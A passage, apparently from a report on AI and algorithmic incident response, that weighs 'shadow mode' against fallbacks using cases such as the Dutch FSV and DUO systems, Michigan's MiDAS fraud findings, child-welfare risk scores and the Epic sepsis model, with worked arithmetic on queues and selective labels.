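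On 27 February 2020 the tax authority removed the server component that directed traffic to FSV, so no one could reach the list. The same day it deleted about half of the entries because they were past the time limit for keeping them. A backup survived, and the data protection authority used a copy of it for its investigation. An operator who removes old outputs from use should keep a locked copy, since it may be the only evidence of who was affected.

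Spreadsheets of FSV data remained after FSV was closed. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) describes 47 internal e-mails with lists of people's FSV entries, most of them showing only whether a person was in FSV. More than three years after the closure, the tax authority was still examining why employees had shared the lists and whether the lists had stayed inside the organisation. In an earlier letter to the Tweede Kamer, the state secretary for finance estimated that the tax authority had shared information about some 4,000 citizens with third parties. The estimate is rough because it applies the ratio in a PwC study to a further set of mailboxes.

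The state secretary's 2023 letter describes a second system, the Risk Analysis Model, which combined data from 72 sources. The tax authority "froze and closed" it when the EU's data protection regulation took effect on 25 May 2018, but still had access to part of the underlying database until January 2021. The state secretary had not yet decided whether to investigate the model's effects, so it is unclear whether anyone used that data against a taxpayer after the closure.

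Closing FSV protected people from false suspicion, but it also left sound reports unread. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later wrote that the tax authority had almost stopped using reports of possible non-compliance with tax law. Reports from the sources connected to FSV went into mailboxes, where nobody processed them. When the tax authority sampled them in early 2023, it found that they varied widely and were often too vague, and that no simple criterion would separate out the useful ones.

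### Which incidents shadow mode suits

Stopping every action based on FSV would not have made the system lawful. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €3.7 million, in part because the tax authority had no legal basis for processing the data in FSV. If a system's use of data is unlawful, running it in shadow mode repeats the breach with every new case.

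Intrusions and overloads also continue while a system runs in shadow mode. An intruder who controls the system may read claimants' records without changing any decisions, or alter the log that the operator relies on. An overloaded system uses up the same resources whether or not anyone acts on its outputs, as Cloudflare's firewall rule did in simulate mode.

An incident can be of more than one type. FSV, for example, contained false suspicions and also broke data protection law. In such a case, the operator has to follow the strictest measure that applies. During the first hour, the operator may not know the type of incident. Blocking harmful actions is a sensible start for all four types in the table, but the operator should keep the system running only after ruling out the last three or bringing them under control.

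| Type of incident | Does shadow mode suit it? | Reason | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs, such as refusals of eligible people | Yes, if the cut includes stored outputs and copies | The harm reaches people through the outputs | Shadow mode, or a block on adverse outputs alone if the approvals are sound |
| Unlawful data use | No | The system keeps using the data | Stop the processing and lock the stored data |
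| Intrusion | Only if the operator can isolate the system | The intruder may read data, change the log or reopen a route | Withdraw credentials, cut network access and preserve the evidence; shut down if isolation fails |
| Overload | Only if the operator can limit the load | The system uses resources even when its outputs have no effect | Send it fewer cases or shut it down |

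## Who or what decides in the meantime

New cases keep arriving after an operator cuts off a system's outputs, and a fallback has to decide them. The case for shadow mode depends partly on this fallback doing less harm than the faulty system would have. An operator can't take that for granted, because it usually has to choose a fallback from the staff and software available at the time.

### Four fallbacks

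| Fallback | Where it can work | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide each case on the evidence | Any decision, if the office has enough trained staff | Long queues, and the staff's own mistakes and prejudices |
| An older rule set, or an earlier version of the software, decides automatically | Decisions that the old rules still cover | Repeats old faults and applies outdated law |
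| Random selection picks the cases to check | Systems that choose whom to investigate | Sends inspectors to honest people and misses more abuse |
| No decision: cases wait until the system works again | Cases where a wait does little damage | Leaves everyone waiting, including people the system would have paid that day |

An older rule set is quick to switch on, but often nobody has maintained it. If parliament raised the savings limit for a benefit last year, the old rules will reject claims from people who now qualify. Random selection is defensible for choosing which claims to inspect, but not for deciding who gets paid.

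### How quickly a queue grows

Suppose a benefit system makes 5,000 decisions a day, and a caseworker needs 20 minutes for each. If a caseworker has six productive hours in a day, the office needs about 278 caseworkers to keep up. An office with only 100 can decide 1,800 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 3,200 a day and reaches 96,000 after 30 working days. If the repaired system then takes over new claims, the 100 caseworkers still need about 53 more working days to finish the old ones, unless the operator trusts the repaired system with those too.

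Twenty minutes is an assumption, but it isn't unreasonably high. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, 2026) timed teams of child protection staff in Douglas County, Colorado, as they decided which reports to investigate. The teams took 12 minutes per report on average, with a range of 1 to 40 minutes. For a team of four, the average report would take about 49 minutes of staff time.

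None of the 96,000 people in the queue has received a refusal, but rent is still due while they wait. The operator caused the delay by withholding the system's outputs, so the delay is a consequential action and should be compared with the effects of leaving the faulty system running.

The fallback adds 3,200 people to the queue each day, while the faulty system would have wrongly refused a share e of 5,000 claimants. Suppose that a wrong refusal is w times as harmful as a wait of the same length, that caseworkers make no mistakes, and that everyone in the queue is entitled to the benefit. The fallback then does less harm only if 5,000 × e × w is greater than 3,200, or e is greater than 0.64/w. If a wrong refusal is ten times as harmful as a wait, the fallback is the better choice only if the system would wrongly refuse more than 6.4% of claimants. This threshold falls if some people in the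 queue would not have qualified anyway, and rises if caseworkers make mistakes.

The operator can't measure w, and early in an incident it may not know e either. It knows how many caseworkers it has, and if the approvals are sound, it can shorten their queue by sending them only the refusals. The office can also pay everyone in the queue a provisional amount, although people who turn out not to qualify may owe money they have already spent.

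### Random checks on Dutch students

The Dutch education minister chose random selection as a fallback in June 2023. Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the agency that pays student grants, gives students who live away from home about €2,000 a year more than those who live with their parents. Some students claim the higher grant while living at home, so DUO sent inspectors to check addresses.

An algorithm helped to choose which students to check. In written answers to parliament, which the Tweede Kamer published as *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2023), the minister said that DUO had developed it with municipalities and their fraud investigators in a pilot before the law on these grants took effect in 2012. They built it from the characteristics and behaviour of students who received the higher grant, then adjusted it after checks in the pilot regions. Dutch News' *10,000 students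 accused of grant fraud to be refunded* lists age and type of education among the risk indicators. Students who lived with a brother or an aunt also counted as a risk, although the law entitled them to the higher grant. DUO's investigators decided which of the selected students to visit. Between 2012 and 2023, officials visited almost 27,000 students, and DUO accused nearly 10,000 of fraud.

In June 2023 journalists reported that DUO was accusing students from ethnic minorities noticeably more often than others. They had spoken to 32 lawyers, and 97% of those lawyers' 376 cases involved such students. The minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, could not confirm the percentage because DUO held no data that directly showed a student's migration background. DUO told him the algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality, but he could not yet rule out an indirect effect.

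On 22 June, without waiting for proof, Dijkgraaf told parliament that until further notice DUO would check only a random sample of students living away from home, using no other criteria. He kept to this for the new academic year, when university students regained the right to the higher grant and the number of students to check rose. He conceded in parliament that random checks were "undoubtedly less effective", according to Cursor's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*.

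DUO shut the algorithm down and fell back on random selection. It did not run the algorithm in shadow mode, and the minister did not ask it to keep scoring students and recording the results.

In a made-up example, 5% of students with the higher grant cheat, and a good selection model can find groups in which 20% do. A thousand visits chosen by the model catch 200 cheats and send inspectors to 800 honest students. If the office falls back on random visits, a thousand of them catch 50 cheats and send inspectors to 950 honest students. The office loses money, but honest students of every background run the same risk of a visit. A random sample also provides evidence about fraud among students whom the algorithm would not have selected.

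The investigation confirmed the journalists' suspicion. Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that the consultancy PwC found indirect discrimination and that the government apologised in March 2024. Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, later set aside €61 million to refund about 10,000 students and former students, partly to spare those contesting their cases a long legal process.

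PwC found that DUO staff already knew in 2010 that colleagues mainly picked vocational students with names that did not sound Dutch for home visits. If the minister had handed the selection back to staff in 2023, the discrimination could have continued without the software. The random draw prevented this because nobody chose which students to visit.

But the random draw changed only who was checked. A few years after 2010, DUO noticed a bias in the reports of the external inspectors who made the home visits, and apparently did nothing about it. Students also still had to produce hard evidence against an accusation that DUO only needed to make plausible. Dijkgraaf declined to change that rule before the investigation was complete. The ministry did begin evaluating every home visit in June 2023, which could catch some of the errors that a random draw leaves in place.

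### Caseworkers who see the score and caseworkers who do not

When caseworkers are the fallback, the operator has to decide whether to show them the suspect output. Showing it puts the office in advisory mode, which has some appeal because staff might use the good scores and reject the bad ones. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers check whether staff can do that.

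Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculates the scores staff should have seen and compares them with what staff did.

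The staff had begun to follow the tool, but they still used their own judgment. Of the calls whose correct score would have required a supervisor's approval to drop, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. They often noticed that something was wrong when the fault had lowered a score. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. More than half of the underrated calls they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

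Staff corrected inflated scores less reliably. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool wrongly marked as needing approval to drop, compared with 66% of all calls with that mark. Some of the wrongly marked calls may have deserved an investigation anyway, since most of the errors were small. But outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no comparable correction of inflated scores. In a benefit office, inflated fraud scores are the more worrying error because they put honest claimants under suspicion.

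The researchers point to working conditions that probably helped. Staff could still open the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They saw only the score, without the values behind it, so they had no convenient summary to rely on instead of reading the file. An office without these conditions shouldn't expect its staff to do as well.

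Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 meetings in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports of child maltreatment. Douglas County had randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score and others to work without it. Teams with the score looked it up only after they had read and discussed the family's history and the new report. High scores changed their decision in just two cases. They usually explained away scores that conflicted with their judgment, for example by arguing that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past. None of them questioned a score that matched their judgment.

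This suggests that caseworkers who form a view before they see a score are hard to sway. But both changed decisions went from no investigation to an investigation, so a faulty high score could have led the team to investigate a family it had meant to leave alone. The county had also only just introduced the tool, and the staff knew researchers were recording them. They might have deferred to the tool more after several years of using it and under pressure to clear a queue.

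Hiding a score can also do harm if the score is sound. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which some child protection workers saw an algorithm's assessment while they allocated investigations. Access to the assessments reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and reduced the surveillance of Black children. If a fault affects only a few scores and the operator hides them all, children may lose that protection. The algorithm in the trial was working properly, though, and an operator doesn't yet know during an incident which scores it can trust. It should therefore hide them first and show the sound ones again once it can identify them.

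### Fraud findings in Michigan

The hotline staff in Allegheny County could compare a wrong score with correct records. Michigan's unemployment agency is an example of what can happen when staff and software make the same mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to identify fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits and to assess penalties. It then stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone and had trained staff decide them instead.

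The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed its old fraud findings. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which the computer had started the process and then passed the case to an investigator. An earlier, smaller review had found an error rate of 93% in about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone (Associated Press, 2017).

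The gap between 85% and 44% does not show how many errors the investigators prevented, because the computer may have sent them a different kind of case. A reversal also does not mean that the claimant was owed the money. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. At the time, Michigan law set fraud penalties at 400%. A wrong finding of fraud can therefore be much worse than a wait, which is a reason to choose a high w in the comparison with a queue.

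The reasons for the reversals show why human involvement helped so little. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, from May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that it had by then reversed 6,872 determinations in cases that staff had handled. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the person seems to have worked while claiming and concealed it. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who averaged wages this way would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer, however carefully they read the file.

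Another 15% of these reversals came after staff reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% the agency already held information that had arrived after the decision. An office can guard against both by asking claimants for their side and waiting for a reply before making an adverse decision. To deal with the averaging, it needs to know which rules its staff share with the software and suspend any that might be the cause.

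These precautions take time. By early May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement, roughly 170 per working day since the start of the year. To confirm a finding based on averaged wages, staff needed a weekly breakdown from the employer, and many employers were slow to provide one.

Michigan also passed a law that requires a person to verify any finding of fraud. The reversals suggest that this law protects claimants only if that person has other evidence or a better rule than the computer. Judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that people appealed in the year to September 2016, most of which fell after the computer had stopped deciding fraud cases alone. Those appeals covered more than fraud and often brought out new facts, so the figure is not an error rate for staff, but it gives little reason to assume that a human fallback is accurate.

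### Whether staff can still do the work unaided

Allegheny County's staff had learned the job before they had a scoring tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who join after a tool arrives would be as good at spotting its mistakes. The same doubt applies to anyone who has to take over from a system after years of relying on it.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

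The fall may have another cause, because the researchers did not assign doctors to the software at random. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, so heavier workloads could explain part of the fall. That is little reassurance for a benefit office, since its caseworkers will also have more work when they take over from a system.

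A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software and 27.2% after the researchers withdrew it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then to 36.3% without it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

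In the Polish study, doctors worked without the software on some patients while they still had it for others, whereas the doctors in the Norwegian study had lost it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian design is closer to an incident, in which the operator withdraws a system's output from everyone. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error would allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

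Neither study covers the harder case of people who have stopped doing the work themselves. All of these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, with or without software, while a caseworker in an automated office may not have decided a claim for years. Staff who still review the system's refusals practise on a narrow range of claims, and new staff may never have worked out an award from the documents.

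An office could keep its staff in practice by routinely giving them a random 1% of claims to decide without the system. At 5,000 claims a day, that is 50 claims, or a full day's work for about three caseworkers. If the office rotated the work among all 278 people it would need in an incident, each would get one day of practice every 100 working days. That would probably be enough to show which instructions are out of date and who can no longer open the old records, but not to make anyone fast. The office should therefore expect each decision to take longer than 20 minutes in the first weeks of an incident, and the queue to grow by more than 3,200 claims a day.

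## What the shadow record can and cannot show

The case for shadow mode also requires that the operator learn something from keeping the system running that it would not learn from shutting it down. How much the operator learns depends on what it records for each case and whether anyone later finds out what the right decision would have been.

### What to record for each case

| Item | Why the operator needs it |
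|---|---|
| **Inputs**, exactly as the system received them, with the time | To spot a broken data feed and to run the same case again later |
| **Version** of the model or rules, with its thresholds and settings | To avoid mixing results from before and after a change |
| **Output**, including errors, blanks and the time it took | To count what the system would have done and notice when it fails to answer |
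| **Action** the output would have triggered | The same score can mean a refusal under one threshold and nothing under another |
| **Fallback's decision**, with its date and who or what made it | To compare the two and see who acted first |
| **Later outcome**, such as an appeal or an inspection, and why somebody examined the case | To judge who was right, and how far the examined cases resemble the rest |

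If the shadow record lacks one field, the others may not answer the operator's question. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) describes a shadow run of a controller that recommends how much text and how many tools an AI agent should use. The controller's main purpose was to save tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). The researchers could not estimate from the log how many it would have saved, because they logged its recommendations but not the number of tokens the agent used.

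An operator who saves only scores and decisions can see that the system would have refused a claim, but not whether the system misread the claimant's savings. The office may also have a legal duty to keep the full log as evidence.

### What the operator can see without knowing the right answer

The operator can find some faults in the log before anyone reviews a claim. They can count how many claims the system would refuse each day and how often an input arrives late or empty, and measure how long each output takes. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of medical prediction models, recommends silent evaluation for the same purposes.

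The operator can also compare current cases with those the developers used to build the system. A large difference may be a sign of dataset shift, a change in the incoming cases that makes a model less accurate than when it was built. But some changes do no harm, so an operator who finds a difference still has to check whether the outputs have become worse. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes hospital monitoring software that detected a shift when one hospital changed how many of certain blood tests it ran, but not when two others switched to a more sensitive heart test.

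Comparing the system's outputs with the fallback's decisions helps staff choose which files to read. For example, if the system would refuse 120 of a day's 1,000 claims and caseworkers refuse 70, with 50 claims on both lists, they disagree about 90 claims. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing all 90 takes 30 hours. If most of the disputed refusals depend on the same earnings feed, that feed is a likely place to find the cause.

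But agreement doesn't show that a decision is right. The 50 shared refusals could all be wrong, as when staff at Michigan's unemployment agency averaged people's wages the same way its computer did. Some medical trials have the same weakness. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* reports a one-month silent trial at Heidelberg University Hospital, in which researchers ran an AI agent on 64 cancer cases just before a board of specialists discussed them. They treated the board's recommendation as the correct answer, so an agent that repeated the board's mistakes would have scored well.

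The shadow record can also show differences between groups. If the system would refuse 12% of claimants from one group and 6% from another, the operator can see the gap without knowing who was entitled to the benefit. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves this comparison out of its analysis for that reason and concentrates on measures that depend on people's true outcomes. The operator does need to know which group each claimant belongs to, and the Dutch student grants agency had no such data on migration background. The operator also can't tell from the gap how many of the refusals are wrong. Somebody has to establish the facts of the claims to find that out.

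### Sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. The Epic Sepsis Model, developed by Epic Systems, gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospitals sent staff an alert when the score reached 6. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the university paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

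*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked the nurses' reports against scores from four health systems, including Michigan's. It compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

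Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so some of the healthier patients were missing, but their absence can't explain the whole rise. Even if none of them had ever triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been only 14%. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives two possible explanations: the patients were sicker, or dataset shift had made the model less accurate. Wong and colleagues could not choose between them because they did not measure accuracy. In either case, the university had good reason to pause the alerts, because nurses can answer only a limited number.

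In a separate study at Michigan, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured accuracy across 77,582 hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020 (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of those stays. The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and a model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5.

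| Scores that the researchers counted | AUROC | Flagged stays that had sepsis | Sepsis stays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores from before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The 0.62 is close to the 0.63 that *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives for an earlier evaluation at a large academic hospital. The 0.47 is no better than guessing. Doctors usually suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal definition, and in 85% of the sepsis stays they had ordered a relevant test or treatment by then. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so its score can rise because a doctor has recognised the illness, which Kamran and colleagues compare to looking over the clinicians' shoulders.

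Part of the fall occurs because the model has less information early in a stay. A comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51, but the Epic model's score fell more.

In shadow mode, the staff who act as the fallback also create some of the system's inputs, so the system can appear to detect problems that staff found first. Suppose a caseworker distrusts a claim and asks for bank statements, and that request raises a fraud model's score. If the statements confirm the fraud, the log will make it look as if the model detected it. The operator should therefore judge the system only on outputs from before staff first acted on a case, which requires accurate times for both the outputs and the staff actions.

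The university may have been running the model in something close to shadow mode. Both studies use scores from dates after the pause, and Wong and colleagues describe theirs as prospective, so the model probably kept scoring patients after the alerts stopped. Neither paper uses the term shadow mode or reports when the alerts resumed. It is also unclear whether staff could still look up the scores. If they could, that would have broken the third condition of shadow mode.

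The scores from the pause cannot show why alerts rose, but Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well. This makes the sicker patients a more likely explanation than a loss of accuracy, though a model can rank patients correctly and still give all of them scores that are too high. Their study appeared almost four years after the pause, whereas an operator needs this kind of analysis within days during an incident.

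### A model that failed on new kidney images

A team in Toronto used a silent trial to find a fault in a model and then correct it. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that may go away, would need surgery. On images held back from the training data, it had an AUROC of 0.90. *The silent trial* reports that the AUROC was 0.50 on 523 kidneys when the team ran the model on new patients between August and December 2020 without showing doctors the predictions. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

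The team suspected three differences between the old and new data. The new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the training images had been JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When they kept age and side in the model and saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to it, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

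That figure comes from the same kidneys the team had used to find the fault, so it might be too favourable. They therefore retrained the model on both sets of data and tested it silently on another 711 kidneys, where it reached 0.91. This is better evidence that the corrected system worked, although the extra training may account for part of the improvement. It still flagged almost half of the kidneys that did not need surgery.

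The team also checked the results by patient group. The model caught every obstructed kidney in girls, but there were only six in that test. A benefit office will have the same difficulty with small groups of claimants, even when its log is large.

Errors in file formats and similar details are easy to overlook because the software keeps running. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, describes software that filled in missing values differently during training and prediction. This changed the AUROC by 0.13 without causing an error message. The researchers found the mismatch by checking stored files, which gives operators a reason to save the exact inputs as well as the results.

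A more recent silent trial also produced worse results than tests on past records. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to find side effects of cancer treatment in doctors' notes. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, combines the share of its findings that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The system scored 0.92 for current side effects in 263 past notes. During three months of silent use in 2025, it scored 0.72 for current and 0.79 for past side effects on 884 new notes.

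These figures are not strictly comparable, because the silent trial combined judgments about severity, cause and certainty. Gallifant and colleagues think changes in the patients and in how doctors write notes probably explain the decline, but did not test this. They could calculate the scores because people had reviewed the notes and provided answers to compare with the system's. A benefit office would need a similar review and would have to staff it during an incident.

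### Would a replay have found the same faults?

The Toronto team could probably have found the image fault without a live run. *AI as an intervention* argues that comparing the two groups of patients before the silent trial could have saved time and resources. A replay of the original PNG files would also have reproduced the bad predictions. Researchers could calculate the number of sepsis alerts and the AUROC from saved patient records, if the records included the time of each entry.

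The shadow run of the agent controller supports the same conclusion. The live run mainly showed that the controller could make and log recommendations within its limits without intentionally affecting the agent. It also showed that the controller switched to its backup behaviour more in some environments than others. The researchers separately replayed old tasks and found that the controller gave the agent too few tools in 64.1% of the programming tasks that needed them. A correction reduced the share to 1.0%.

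A live run is better than a replay at catching faults in data delivery. If an earnings feed arrives an hour late, the system may decide claims with the earnings field empty, while a replay that evening uses the complete file and shows no error. The same can happen if the system queries an outside service whose answers change during the day. A live run also gives results sooner, so the operator can see on Tuesday morning whether Monday night's correction worked on new claims.

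An operator that shuts the system down but saves every incoming case in its original form can recover much of the information a shadow record would provide, which weakens the case for shadow mode. However, many offices rely on the system itself to collect and store the data, so they would have to build another way to save cases before shutting it down.

### When staff check only some of the claims

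For some predictions, the true answer becomes known without any extra work. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run of a model that predicted how long children would stay in a London hospital. Once a child went home, the team knew the actual length of stay, whatever the model had predicted.

Fraud is different, because an office usually learns the truth only about claims that someone investigates. This is the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcome becomes known. In bail decisions, for example, a court can learn whether a defendant reoffends while awaiting trial only if a judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the term in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and notes that medical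 researchers had studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since the 1980s.

*AI as an intervention* gives the example of a model that looks for heart disease in ECGs, which are cheap recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers know the true diagnosis only for patients who also had a heart ultrasound, which costs about 20 times as much. The model's alerts may be right less often for the other patients, because the disease is probably rarer among people whom no doctor sent for an ultrasound.

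Suppose that a benefit system in shadow mode would flag 300 of 5,000 claims as fraudulent. Caseworkers, who can't see the flags, happen to examine 40 of the 300 and confirm fraud in 24. The system seems to be right 60% of the time. But the caseworkers examined those claims because something looked suspicious, so the other 260 may be very different. If u is the number of fraudulent claims among the 260, the system's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is

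precision = (24 + u) / 300

The log is consistent with any precision from 8% (24/300), if none of the 260 is fraudulent, to about 95% (284/300), if all of them are. More days of logging will not narrow this range if staff keep examining the same small share of flagged claims.

The office can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the 260 unchecked claims. If it picks 50 and confirms fraud in 10, it can estimate that about 20% of the 260, or 52 claims, are fraudulent. The estimated precision is then (24 + 52)/300, or about 25%, less than half the 60% found in the caseworkers' own checks. With only 50 claims in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 37%. Even so, most of the flags are probably wrong.

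*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the conditions for replacing a range with a single estimate. Among cases with the same recorded details, which ones are examined must not depend on the true answer, and every kind of case must have some chance of being examined. Caseworkers can break the first condition by choosing cases based on something that is not in the data, such as a nervous answer on the telephone. Examining a random sample satisfies both conditions.

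Random checks of flagged claims create a problem for shadow mode. If the office investigates someone because the system flagged their claim, the system's output has affected that person, and the third condition no longer holds. The office can reduce the effect by waiting until the claim has been decided and then reviewing documents it already has, without contacting the claimant or delaying payment. But those documents may not be enough to establish fraud. If they aren't, the office has to draw the sample from all claims, regardless of the system's output. To get about 50 of the 260, it would need to check about 960 of the 5,000 claims, or 19%. A fallback that already selects people at random, as the Dutch student grants agency did for home visits, provides such a sample with no additional checks.

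The office also needs to know what the system misses. If the office checks 200 random claims from the 4,700 that the system did not flag and finds fraud in two, that suggests about 47 missed cases. The system would then catch 76 of 123 fraudulent claims, or 62%. But with only two cases found, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 168, so the system might catch as little as 31% of the fraud or as much as 93%. Measuring rare errors takes many checks, including wrong refusals if the system makes few of them.

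Sometimes even a careful check cannot establish the correct answer. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of recovery in neurological patients, where a treatment decision can make it impossible to know whether the patient would have recovered. It uses standard accuracy measures for patients whose outcomes are certain and compares predictions with experts' judgments for the rest. A benefit office could likewise use expert judgment when old employment records no longer exist. If it mixed those cases with the confirmed ones, readers could mistake an expert's guess for a fact.

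The operator should also be careful about using the examined claims to repair a learned system. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) includes a small mathematical example in which a system accepts only one type of applicant, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on those applicants pushes the model to the most extreme setting available. Nothing in the data can correct it, because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

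### Decisions that nobody carried out

Even if the office knew the truth about every claim, the log would not show how people would have reacted to the system's decisions. A person who receives a refusal might send a missing payslip, appeal, borrow money or give up. When the system would have refused a claim but the fallback pays it, none of this happens. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this in terms of causal inference. Each person has a possible outcome Y(d) for each decision d, but the office can observe only the outcome of the decision they received. If an office never makes a particular decision for some kind of person, it has no information about that decision's effect on them.

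The best evidence about these reactions therefore comes from people the suspect system refused before the switch. An office can count how many of them appealed, for example. New claims can't provide this evidence, however long the shadow run lasts.

The log also cannot show how staff would have used the outputs. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that a silent run of software that examines tissue samples can test its accuracy, speed and reliability, but cannot directly establish whether it would save pathologists time. Gallifant and colleagues needed a separate experiment to answer that kind of question, because their system had no effect on anyone's work during its three months of silent use. They had 17 research staff review notes both with and without the AI system's help, in a random order. With its help, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and staff agreed with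 one another more often. The researchers warn that the agreement may have come partly from staff accepting the system's suggestions too readily.

For an AI agent, the gap between the log and what would really have happened widens with each step, as in the dry run of the benefit agent. *A Stackelberg Framework* deals with this by having the controller base its recommendation at each turn on the agent's real situation, while the agent follows its existing settings. But the researchers never see what would have happened if the agent had accepted the recommendation.

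An operator can instead let the agent continue in a simulation of what happens next. *SeqRoute* (2026), a system that chooses which language model should answer each question in a conversation, was trained this way. To explore answers that real users had never received, a second model played one of 12 characters, such as a confused user or a demanding client, and wrote the user's next questions. This can produce useful test cases, but the conversations are invented.

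Small errors in such a simulation add up. If each invented reply has a 90% chance of leading the agent to the same next step as the real reply, the chance that ten replies in a row do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

During an incident, it is safer to compare an agent with the caseworker one step at a time. After each action the caseworker takes, the operator can give the agent the real file and record what it would do next. This can show that the agent would have closed a claim without asking for a missing payslip, but not whether it would have noticed the mistake and reopened the claim a week later.

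## Scoring people without acting on the score

In shadow mode, the system still reads people's bank statements, earnings or medical files. At 5,000 claims a day, it would score 150,000 claims in 30 working days. The case for shadow mode rests on the assumption that this does not wrong the claimants as long as nobody acts on the score. Some laws support that assumption because they regulate decisions, but others regulate any use of personal data, including its use to produce a hidden score.

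### When a score counts as a decision

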